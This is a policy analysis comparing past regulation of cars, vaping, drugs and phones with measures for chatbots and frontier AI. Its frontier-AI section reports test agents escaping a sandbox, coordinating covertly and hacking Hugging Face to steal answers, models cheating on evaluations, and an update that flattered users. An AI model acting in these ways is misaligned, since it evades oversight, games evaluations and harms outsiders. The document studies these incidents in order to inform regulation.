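- A federal judge has let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, pursue its claim that ChatGPT fed his delusions (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).
- In September 2026, thirty people present at a school shooting in British Columbia sued OpenAI, as Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports. Families of seven other victims had already sued, alleging that the company failed to warn the police about the suspect.
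- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

State governments have also sued, with Kentucky suing Character.AI in January 2026 and eight states suing OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta had just settled. The complaints are therefore better evidence that the states want to act than that each state investigated OpenAI separately.

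Transcripts in these cases can show what a chatbot wrote, evidence researchers usually lack, but not what the person would have done without it. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on their risk, and some would have confided in it. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore weak evidence of its overall effect. But if ChatGPT raised the risk by just 1 percent, it would cause about 700 deaths a year, and national statistics would not reveal them.

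### Changes to the products

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link to a teenager's account, set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. It also began switching emotional conversations to a more careful model, one message at a time. In October it updated GPT-5, by then its default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and reported these results:

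| Kind of conversation | Fall in flawed replies in real use | Acceptable replies on a hard test, before and after | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

These figures all show improvement, but by different amounts. On the hard test, flawed replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73 to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent, while clinicians found a reduction of 39 percent. The results differ partly because the test compared two versions of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so whether a reply is "acceptable" is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI evaluated its own product, and it measured replies rather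 than effects on users, so these figures don't show whether fewer users came to harm.

The parental controls work only if parents use them, and many parents don't know that their child uses chatbots. In January 2026 OpenAI therefore began to estimate which users are under 18, using signs such as the times of day they are active and the age of their account. Users judged to be minors get a more restricted ChatGPT, and adults restricted by mistake can regain full access by proving their age. Such mistakes are unavoidable. If a tenth of users were minors, and the system caught 90 percent of them but also misjudged 5 percent of adults, a third of the people it restricted would be adults.

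Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours a day of open-ended conversation with its characters, then ended these conversations for them on November 25, 2025. This is the strongest restriction any large chatbot company has placed on teenagers, but they can switch to another chatbot in seconds. McClain and colleagues finished surveying six weeks before the ban, so repeating the survey would show whether emotional use among teenagers fell or moved to other chatbots.

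### Companion-chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for customer service and some other uses. Operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- keep and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service
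- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors

Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, though the reports won't show whether those users got help.

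The crisis procedure is probably the most useful part, since it changes what the chatbot does at a dangerous moment. Most people will never see the three-hour reminder, because few talk for that long. Some of the heaviest users may see it, but in studies, disclaimers on chatbot answers did little to improve people's judgment. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the operator could show they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared it would amount to a ban.

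The federal government has mostly asked companies for information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The next month, two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but not those that protect children. Australia, which also has an age limit for social media, has required companion chatbots since March 2026 to check users' ages before offering sexual content or material about self-harm.

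### What restrictions could cost

Some isolated people value chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Like the lawsuits, this evidence is weak because it relies on individual accounts and nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot, so it would be inconsistent to believe one set of accounts and dismiss the other.

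Sudden changes can also hurt users who are attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that even reminders that a chatbot isn't human could distress lonely people, who usually know this already. The trials of ordinary chatbots found little average benefit for users to lose, but most of their participants were not isolated.

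Age checks create risks for everyone who has to pass one. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained identity documents of about 70,000 users from an outside contractor. Many of those users had submitted the documents to prove their age. A leak that connected a person's name to months of conversations about depression would be worse. Estimating age from behavior spares most adults from showing a document, but it requires the company to analyze how they use the product. Alerts to parents could save a child whose parents did not know of the danger, but they could also stop a child who is afraid of their parents from asking for help.

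## Which measures worked, and under what conditions

This comparison covers five of the cases so far: cars, e-cigarettes, social media, AI for court filings, and AI for emotional support. Common use again means use by about one in ten of the relevant population or, for cars, about one vehicle for every ten residents. The first rule for cars dates from 1968, when the first federal vehicle standards took effect.

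| | Cars | E-cigarettes (teenagers) | Social media | AI in court filings | Chatbots for emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common use | 1922 | 2014 | 2006 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Documented harm | 1913 | 2016 | 2022, disputed | 2023 | Not settled |
| First binding national rule (US) | 1968 | 2016 | 2000, on data only | Already in force | None |
| Decline | 1972 (total deaths) | 2020 | None in use | Perhaps 2026 | No data |
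| Common use to rule | 46 years | 2 years | −6 years | Negative | Still open |
| Rule to decline | 4 years | 4 years | None yet | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kind of harm | Death and injury | Nicotine addiction | Distress, disputed | Invented legal sources | Worsened crises, alleged |
| Who bore it | Occupants and pedestrians | Users | Young users | Clients, opponents, courts | Users and their families |
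| Measure with the best evidence | Seat belts plus belt laws | Early taxes | Phone-free classes, for grades only | Better models | Changes to the models |
| Strength of evidence | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak |

For both cars and e-cigarettes, the decline began four years after the rule, but this shared timing is weak evidence that the rules caused it. Car deaths per resident peaked 31 years before the first federal standards, and deaths per mile peaked 59 years before them. Teenage vaping had also begun to fall before the e-cigarette rule had much force.

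Early rules don't necessarily protect people well either. Parliament wrote the Locomotive Act for traction engines, and Congress wrote the children's privacy law to protect data. Neither law did much about the dangers that later worried people.

### Ranking the measures

Researchers measured deaths in one case, use in another and exam scores in a third, so any ranking is rough. This one is based mainly on how much each measure affected harm or risky use.

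| Rank | Kind of measure | Measured effects | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design | Vehicle technology, including belts in use, cut occupants' risk of death by 56% | High |
| 2 | Pre-market approval | Kept thalidomide off the US market; did little about vaping while products stayed on sale | High for one drug, low elsewhere |
| 3 | Price | A $1 tax cut teenage vaping by about 28% before 2020, and less later | Moderate |
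| 4 | Age limits and licenses | Graduated licenses: 26% fewer fatal crashes at 16, 12% more at 18. Australia's social media limit: about 5% less use | Moderate |
| 5 | Liability | Accidents in a group of steel plants halved after compensation laws, partly for other reasons | Low |
| 6 | Information | Nothing from seat-belt advertising; tips cut belief in a false headline from 32% to 24%, for a few weeks | High |
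| 7 | Training | Drivers sent for further education had 0.98 times the crash risk of others | High |

Design changes come first because they protect people who don't know about the danger. But seat belts saved few lives until laws made people wear them, so the most successful measure in any of these cases combined a design change with a law.

Ogburn's steel plant example suggests that liability may deserve a higher ranking. Meta's promised design changes may also turn out to matter, but nobody has measured their effects. Court fines for false citations have had no visible effect.

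Information and training also do poorly in fields far from these cases. *Methodological review*, which covers trials of health literacy, found that every program meant to teach people about their medicines did so, but only two of eight got people to take them more reliably. Diabetes programs taught people about the disease in all four trials but lowered blood sugar in none of the three that measured it. Depression programs were an exception, since most made people more willing to seek or offer help.

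*Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, an analysis of research on many kinds of behavior change, found the largest effects when programs improved people's access to what they needed, gave them social support or built habits. Programs aimed at knowledge, beliefs or general skills changed behavior least. This ranking is close to the one above, although studies of access may differ from studies of knowledge in other ways.

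### Why frightening news worked

The big exception is the 2019 lung-injury outbreak, which probably reduced teenage vaping more than any deliberate campaign did. *Exposure to Negative News Stories About Vaping, and Harm Perceptions of Vaping* uses surveys of 63,380 people aged 16 to 19 in three countries.

| Country | Had seen negative news about vaping, 2017 → early 2020 | Knew vaping is less harmful than smoking, 2017 → early 2020 |
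|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.0% → 64.6% | 61.3% → 34.0% |
| Canada | 16.7% → 56.9% | 66.3% → 43.3% |
| England | 12.6% → 34.2% | 77.3% → 62.2% |

Young people's beliefs changed more in countries where more bad news reached them. This pattern is consistent with the news having an effect, but three countries are too few to prove much. Adults also reacted quickly. *How did beliefs and perceptions about e-cigarettes change after national news coverage* (Morgan, Silver and Cappella, 2021) surveyed current and former smokers in August and September 2019, before and after the outbreak made national headlines. The smokers' average rating of the harm from e-cigarettes rose from 2.67 to 2.90, mostly because of those who had tried them.

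That is a modest shift, and seat-belt messages had changed opinions without changing behavior. The difference probably lies in the kind of harm involved. A seat belt guards against a crash that most drivers never have, whereas the outbreak put healthy young people in the hospital within weeks or months. The share of young people who thought vaping could damage a user's health within a year doubled. Rogers would have called the outbreak a cue to action. It may also have helped that many teenage vapers were casual users who could stop without much trouble, and that Juul withdrew its popular flavors at about the same time.

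Health officials could hardly plan such a campaign, which depended partly on a false belief about nicotine. By August 2020, exposure to negative stories had fallen back to its 2019 level, but teenage use stayed down, perhaps because fewer students had friends who vaped.

### Thalidomide and the cost of delay

Pre-market approval ranks high because of one drug, thalidomide. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched it as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it went on sale in 46 countries, and advertisements called it completely safe until its ban in November 1961.

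The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had reviewed only one before. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The law already required evidence of safety, but applications were approved automatically unless the FDA rejected them within sixty days. Merrell pressed hard for approval, and Kelsey kept refusing because the evidence was inadequate, although no one yet knew about the birth defects. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies whose hands and feet grew directly from their shoulders and hips, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*.

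More than 10,000 children were born with such defects worldwide. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the American number at about 17. These cases occurred because some mothers had obtained the drug abroad and doctors had handed out samples while it was still under investigation.

This is unusually good evidence for a historical case, because the drug and the years were the same and the main difference between countries was permission to sell it. Still, Americans were lucky that the reviewer was stubborn enough not to let the sixty days run out, and that the proof of harm came from other countries. The refusal held up the application for about 14 months, and in that time children born elsewhere were found to have been harmed by the drug. If every country had waited, the defects might have appeared only after a later launch, unless someone had tested the drug in pregnancy first.

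The near miss helped pass the 1962 Drug Amendments, which also required companies to show that a drug worked. Critics soon complained of a "drug lag". Sam Peltzman, who later disputed the benefits of car standards, counted an average of 43 effective new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib. But according to *New Drug Approval*, new drugs also became scarcer in other countries, so the amendments can't explain the whole decline. William Wardell and Louis Lasagna provided better evidence by comparing the United States with Britain. By the late 1960s, new drugs were reaching patients abroad months or years before the FDA approved them.

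Delaying a useful drug can kill people, just as approving a harmful one can, but the victims of delay are harder to identify because they look like any other patients who died of the disease. Children injured by thalidomide, by contrast, could be individually identified. Regulators therefore have a reason to approve drugs too slowly. *Peltzman Revisited* makes a modern version of this argument, estimating that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

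American drug approvals no longer lag behind Europe's. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found that the median review time for cancer drugs approved in the 2010s was 200 days at the FDA and 426 days in Europe. For all drugs that both approved between 2013 and 2023, Europe's approval came about a month later on average (*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*). American companies must still prove that their drugs are safe and effective before selling them, so this requirement need not put a country years behind others, although the trials themselves still take years.

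### Mobile phones and the choice of cases

Cars, vaping and social media come to mind as precedents because people were hurt, or thought they were. We can learn from such cases what reduces a harm once it exists, but not how often fast adoption ends badly. A historian who studied four dangerous products would find harm in all four, whether ten or 90 of every 100 products that spread quickly were dangerous.

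Mobile phones are a useful check because they spread fast and many people expected them to cause brain cancer. American subscribers rose from about 3.5 million in 1989 to 286 million in 2009, according to *Telecommunications* (2012) by GAO, Congress's auditor. In August 1996, about a year after subscriptions passed one for every ten Americans, the Federal Communications Commission's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Environmental Effects of Radiofrequency Radiation* (1996) set binding exposure limits. The limits guarded against the tissue heating that phones' radio waves can cause at high power, but companies could sell phones without first showing that decades of use would not cause cancer.

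In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because two large studies had linked phone use to tumors. Those studies asked people with and without tumors how much they had used a phone years earlier, which is hard to remember accurately.

Later evidence on mobile phones and brain cancer is mostly reassuring. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, reviewed 63 articles for the World Health Organization. Mobile phone users had 1.01 times non-users' risk of glioma, the main type of brain cancer (95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13). The risk did not rise with years of use, hours of calls or number of calls.

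Cancer registry data support the same conclusion. In New Zealand, more than half the population used mobile phones from about 2000 and almost everyone from 2006, yet glioma became slightly less common between 1995 and 2020. Elwood and Karipidis (2026), in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*, say these figures reasonably exclude a 15 percent increase in risk for all users, even if tumors take 20 years to appear. The figures would also exclude a risk 2.5 times as high among the heaviest-using tenth of the population, since that would produce the same overall increase (0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15). A smaller effect, or one confined to fewer people, is still possible.

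Researchers still disagree about whether phone radiation causes tumors. Another of the WHO's commissioned reviews found strong evidence of tumors in male rats, relying heavily on an American experiment from 2018. Korean and Japanese teams tried to confirm that result and found no increase in tumors, according to ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026). However, groups of 70 rats could miss a small rise in a rare cancer. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation agency, also employs Karipidis, who belongs to the commission that recommends exposure limits. Critics think such overlapping roles compromise the reviews, which in their view "provide no assurance of safety" (*The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation*). Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, propose that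 phones make existing tumors grow faster. If so, tumors would be diagnosed earlier and the recorded rate should rise for a time, but New Zealand's rate did not.

Governments have not settled whether phones are dangerous either. In January 2026 the FDA removed web pages saying they were not, while the US health department began a new study (KFF Health News' *HHS Studying Cellphone Effects On Health* (2026)). Scientific advisers have asked IARC to review radio waves again by 2029, but its published schedule to October 2027 does not include them (IARC (2026)).

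Phones have hurt people by distracting drivers, but the harm people feared most has not shown up after about two decades of nearly universal use. So widespread adoption of a technology long before its risks are understood does not always end in disaster.

New medicines give a rough idea of how often hidden faults emerge, because researchers can study every drug approved in a period, not just the notorious ones. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 and found that 32 percent later had a safety problem serious enough for official action. The 123 actions included 61 boxed warnings on labels but only three withdrawals, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. Unexpected safety problems were therefore common but rarely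 disastrous among drugs that had all passed trials. Products not tested before sale could do worse, though most are also less potent than drugs.

Choosing cases by their harm distorts the ranking of measures less, because most of the ranking rests on comparisons within a case, such as between trained and untrained drivers. It does distort before-and-after comparisons, because governments tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and such problems often shrink anyway. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the 2020 vaping rules with the whole fall in vaping after 2019.

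### Conditions that seem to matter

People adapt faster to harm that is quick and visible. Drivers and pedestrians could see collisions, and deaths per mile began to fall decades before any federal standard, although Congress was slow to act even on harm this visible.

Harm is easier to trace to a product when the injury is otherwise rare. Suppose a product causes 1,000 injuries a year. If the same injury otherwise happens ten times a year, doctors will notice almost at once. If it otherwise happens 100,000 times, the product adds only 1 percent, and even good statistics may miss it. The birth defects caused by thalidomide were so rare and distinctive that doctors in two countries connected them with the drug. Depression and suicide have many causes, which is why the arguments over whether social media and chatbots contribute to them have lasted so long.

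Dependence weakens any measure that relies on users' choices, as the shrinking effect of e-cigarette taxes suggests.

The number of sellers matters most for design rules and pre-market approval. A few large companies made most American cars, and one company wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States, so officials knew whom to deal with. It was harder to identify the companies responsible for thousands of unauthorized e-cigarettes, many of which came from small importers. When regulators acted against flavored cartridges, teenagers switched to disposables.

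Whether a measure works seems to depend most on who gains from delay. Pre-market approval by the FDA worked for thalidomide but mostly failed for e-cigarettes. Each further request for data kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, so the company had good reason to supply better evidence. E-cigarette makers could keep selling while they prepared their applications, so they profited each time a deadline was postponed.

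### How much of the harm speed explains

Fast adoption increases harm only if the product has a fault, because more people use it before the fault is fixed. Suppose the number of users grows steadily to 100 million and then stays there, and it takes five years to find and fix a fault. If adoption takes 20 years, people will have used the faulty product for 62.5 million person-years by then. If adoption takes four years, the figure is 300 million, nearly five times as many. Finding and fixing the fault in two and a half years would cut that to 78 million. Finding and fixing faults quickly can therefore make up for most of the extra risk from fast adoption.

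Drug reviews allow a closer look at speed because some are faster than others. A 1992 law led the FDA to adopt deadlines for its decisions. The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved in the months after it (Harvard News Office (2008)). The FDA replied that its own figures showed no statistically significant difference in withdrawals, but the Harvard team rechecked its numbers and stood by them (CTV News, *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

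Downing and colleagues also found that drugs approved near deadlines had 1.9 times as many later safety problems as other drugs. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. Those were probably simpler drugs or better applications, so a short review is not in itself a safeguard. The danger seems to come from rushing a decision before it is ready.

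The other cases also suggest that whether people got hurt depended less on how fast a product spread than on its design and what its maker stood to lose by selling it as it was. Speed mostly affected how many people were hurt before anyone could respond. Cars took more than twenty years to reach one American in ten, yet they killed far more people than any other product here. Phones spread much faster without the cancers people feared. England also had cheap flavored e-cigarettes, but not full-strength Juul, and it had no comparable surge.

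## Which measures could carry over to frontier AI

### How frontier AI differs from cars and e-cigarettes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies can fix these models much faster than carmakers could fix cars. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, while millions of recalled Takata air bags stayed on the road for years. A few companies also serve most users, so regulators who want a change know which companies to contact.

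Other differences make frontier AI harder to control. One model has thousands of uses, and one that answers medical questions well may still give bad tax advice. Capabilities shift within months, so test results go out of date just as fast. Misuse can hurt people who never used the product, as with cars, but the victims don't have to be nearby. A person with a chatbot can attack a company on another continent. Some makers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies.

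In 2026 a frontier model also harmed an outsider while its maker was still testing it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased. Staff turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated system without internet access. AI agents built on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

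About 1,200 agents found a message board and left one another notes there, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, KQED reports. The financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt. A rule that applied only when a product went on sale would have come too late to prevent the attack. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, in The Next Web, notes that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes.

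### Safer defaults

Design changes worked best among the past measures, and the easiest to make is a safer default, a setting chosen by the maker that applies unless the user changes it. OpenAI, for example, gives suspected minors a restricted version of ChatGPT, and companion-chatbot laws in some states already require a few such defaults.

The best evidence that defaults work for AI is the Turkish math experiment with a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Nobody has shown that the teenage version of ChatGPT reduces harm.

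A company can also weaken a default overnight, whereas a car keeps its air bag for life. The company may be tempted to do so if users dislike the default. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute recently warned that many frontier companies were quietly abandoning safety commitments. Defaults that drive users away will probably last only if a rule binds the company's competitors too.

### Staged release and the Utah pilot

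In a staged release, a maker opens a product to more users or uses in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. Graduated driver licenses are the closest precedent.

One example is a pilot that Utah began on October 5, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reports that an AI from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

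The pilot is too new to have shown much, and the number of patients reviewed limits what it could detect. If the first 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 5 percent chance of appearing among the first 500. Samples of this size seem adequate for acne creams, which rarely do serious damage, but would be far too small for blood thinners. The reviews also protect patients only if a bad result can halt the expansion and physicians stay alert after approving dozens of correct prescriptions in a row.

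Large chatbot companies can learn much faster. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and a company with a billion weekly users gives it to 1 percent of them. About 100 people would be harmed in the first week, instead of 10,000 if everyone got the update, and 100 cases are enough for the company to notice if it is looking for that kind of harm. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but mainly learned whether those users liked it.

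The evidence from driving is encouraging but mixed, because graduated licenses may have postponed some crashes instead of preventing them. Staged release also does not cover the period before the first stage, when only the company's own staff use the model, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during that period.

### Testing before deployment

Drug approval is the obvious precedent for testing AI before release, and it kept thalidomide off the American market. The main frontier AI laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act) let companies release a model without a regulator's approval.

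The table draws on a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 and on summaries by three law firms: Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and a summary by O'Melveny.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: general-purpose AI duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
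| Computing operations used in training | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Testing | Large developers publish their own safety plan | Large developers publish their own safety plan | Makers must evaluate the riskiest models |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

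California requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but it sets no standard for these safety plans, so a company can comply with a plan that commits it to little. The state defines "large" developers as those with revenue above $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times as large a share of revenue.

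New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have barred some risky releases, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final law relies on published plans and reports instead. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened registration for developers and that its attorney general created an enforcement unit in November.

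The EU has the strongest powers on paper. The AI Act's duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could stop a company from offering a model that the company hosts, but a recall would not reach copies that users had already downloaded.

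The 2026 break-ins are the first test of these powers. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

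Testing AI models poses a problem that drug regulators don't face, because a model can cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A good score may therefore show only that the model found a way around the test.

Outside testers also depend on the company's permission. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI limited them to events from June 26 through July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

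California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. In November a state report recommended going further, with state standards and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). It also proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law. New York is setting up a center to study whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

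There is no evidence yet that any of these laws has prevented harm. They let a company release a model first and argue about it afterward. They would have more effect if a company had to supply convincing results before releasing its riskiest models, because any delay in supplying them would then hold up its own release.

### Incident reporting

Incident reports let regulators and other companies learn from a failure before it happens again. The nearest precedent is side-effect reporting for drugs already on sale, which helps regulators find problems that trials missed.

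California's SB 53 has required AI incident reports since January 2026, but it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, a major incident. A state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

The cause is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which California, New York and Illinois share. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute each of these conditions. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, since the definition is the same.

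Deciding whether a report is due requires knowing what the agents did and how dangerous it was, which is the information reports are meant to provide. Even a company that must report may give little more than a date and a short summary.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and let officials revise the list of reportable events without a new statute. Companies could include less urgent incidents in periodic reports. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would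 have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress at the time, which gave him a motive to say so, but SB 1047 did require yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

Opponents worry about cost and about revealing secrets. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* argues that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could use. That is a fair objection to publishing everything, but according to the law firm Sidley, SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

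A harder problem is that companies that look for incidents will find more of them. If regulators or newspapers treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, the most careful company will seem the most dangerous, and other companies will learn not to look. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies combine some reports anonymously.

### Restricting dangerous capabilities

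A company can block dangerous requests for everyone, or offer a capability only to people it has checked, much as pharmacies supply some drugs only to people with a prescription. OpenAI's public models have filters that block high-risk hacking requests. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first.

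Nobody knows how many attacks such limits prevent, because people who are refused can try another model. Teenagers similarly switched to other e-cigarettes when regulators acted against one brand. Wiener told Mission Local that "countless" open-source models are already free for anyone to download and change. The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction mainly delays attackers. The delay is of little use unless defenders fix the flaws in the meantime.

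Restrictions on public use also don't cover a company's own staff. RAISE will require large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, and SB 53 imposes a similar duty. These reports could matter more than any filter on the public product, since companies usually have their most capable models before the public does and sometimes run them with fewer safeguards.

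### Liability and insurance

Liability makes companies pay for harm, so they have a reason to prevent it. The best precedent is workers' compensation laws, which probably helped make steel plants safer.

The largest test in AI so far is a lawsuit over the same break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that missing safeguards led to it (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI built agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds no clear answer in existing law. The main federal law against hacking was written for people who break in on purpose, and nobody seems to have told these agents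 to attack Hugging Face.

US legislators have mostly avoided the question of developer liability. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that the bills that followed SB 1047 had dropped its developer liability, and RAISE doesn't let injured people sue under it. By contrast, from December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply product liability rules that cover software, including AI, and don't require claimants to prove carelessness. Claimants must still show that a defect caused the harm, which will be difficult when the harm is a suicide or a bad decision.

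Liability also gives companies too little incentive to reduce the largest risks, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company expects to pay only $0.5 billion, so it has a tenth of the proper incentive to prevent the accident.

Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap and reward safer companies with lower premiums. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and frontier AI has few. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can also reward the wrong thing, as Allstate did with its discount for driver education. Better incident reports would help insurers learn which precautions reduce losses.

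### User licenses

A license could require people to show that they understand AI's faults before they use it. Driver licensing is the precedent, but the trials of driver education and AI training give little reason to expect that a course and a test would prevent many mistakes. Europe requires staff training but not a test.

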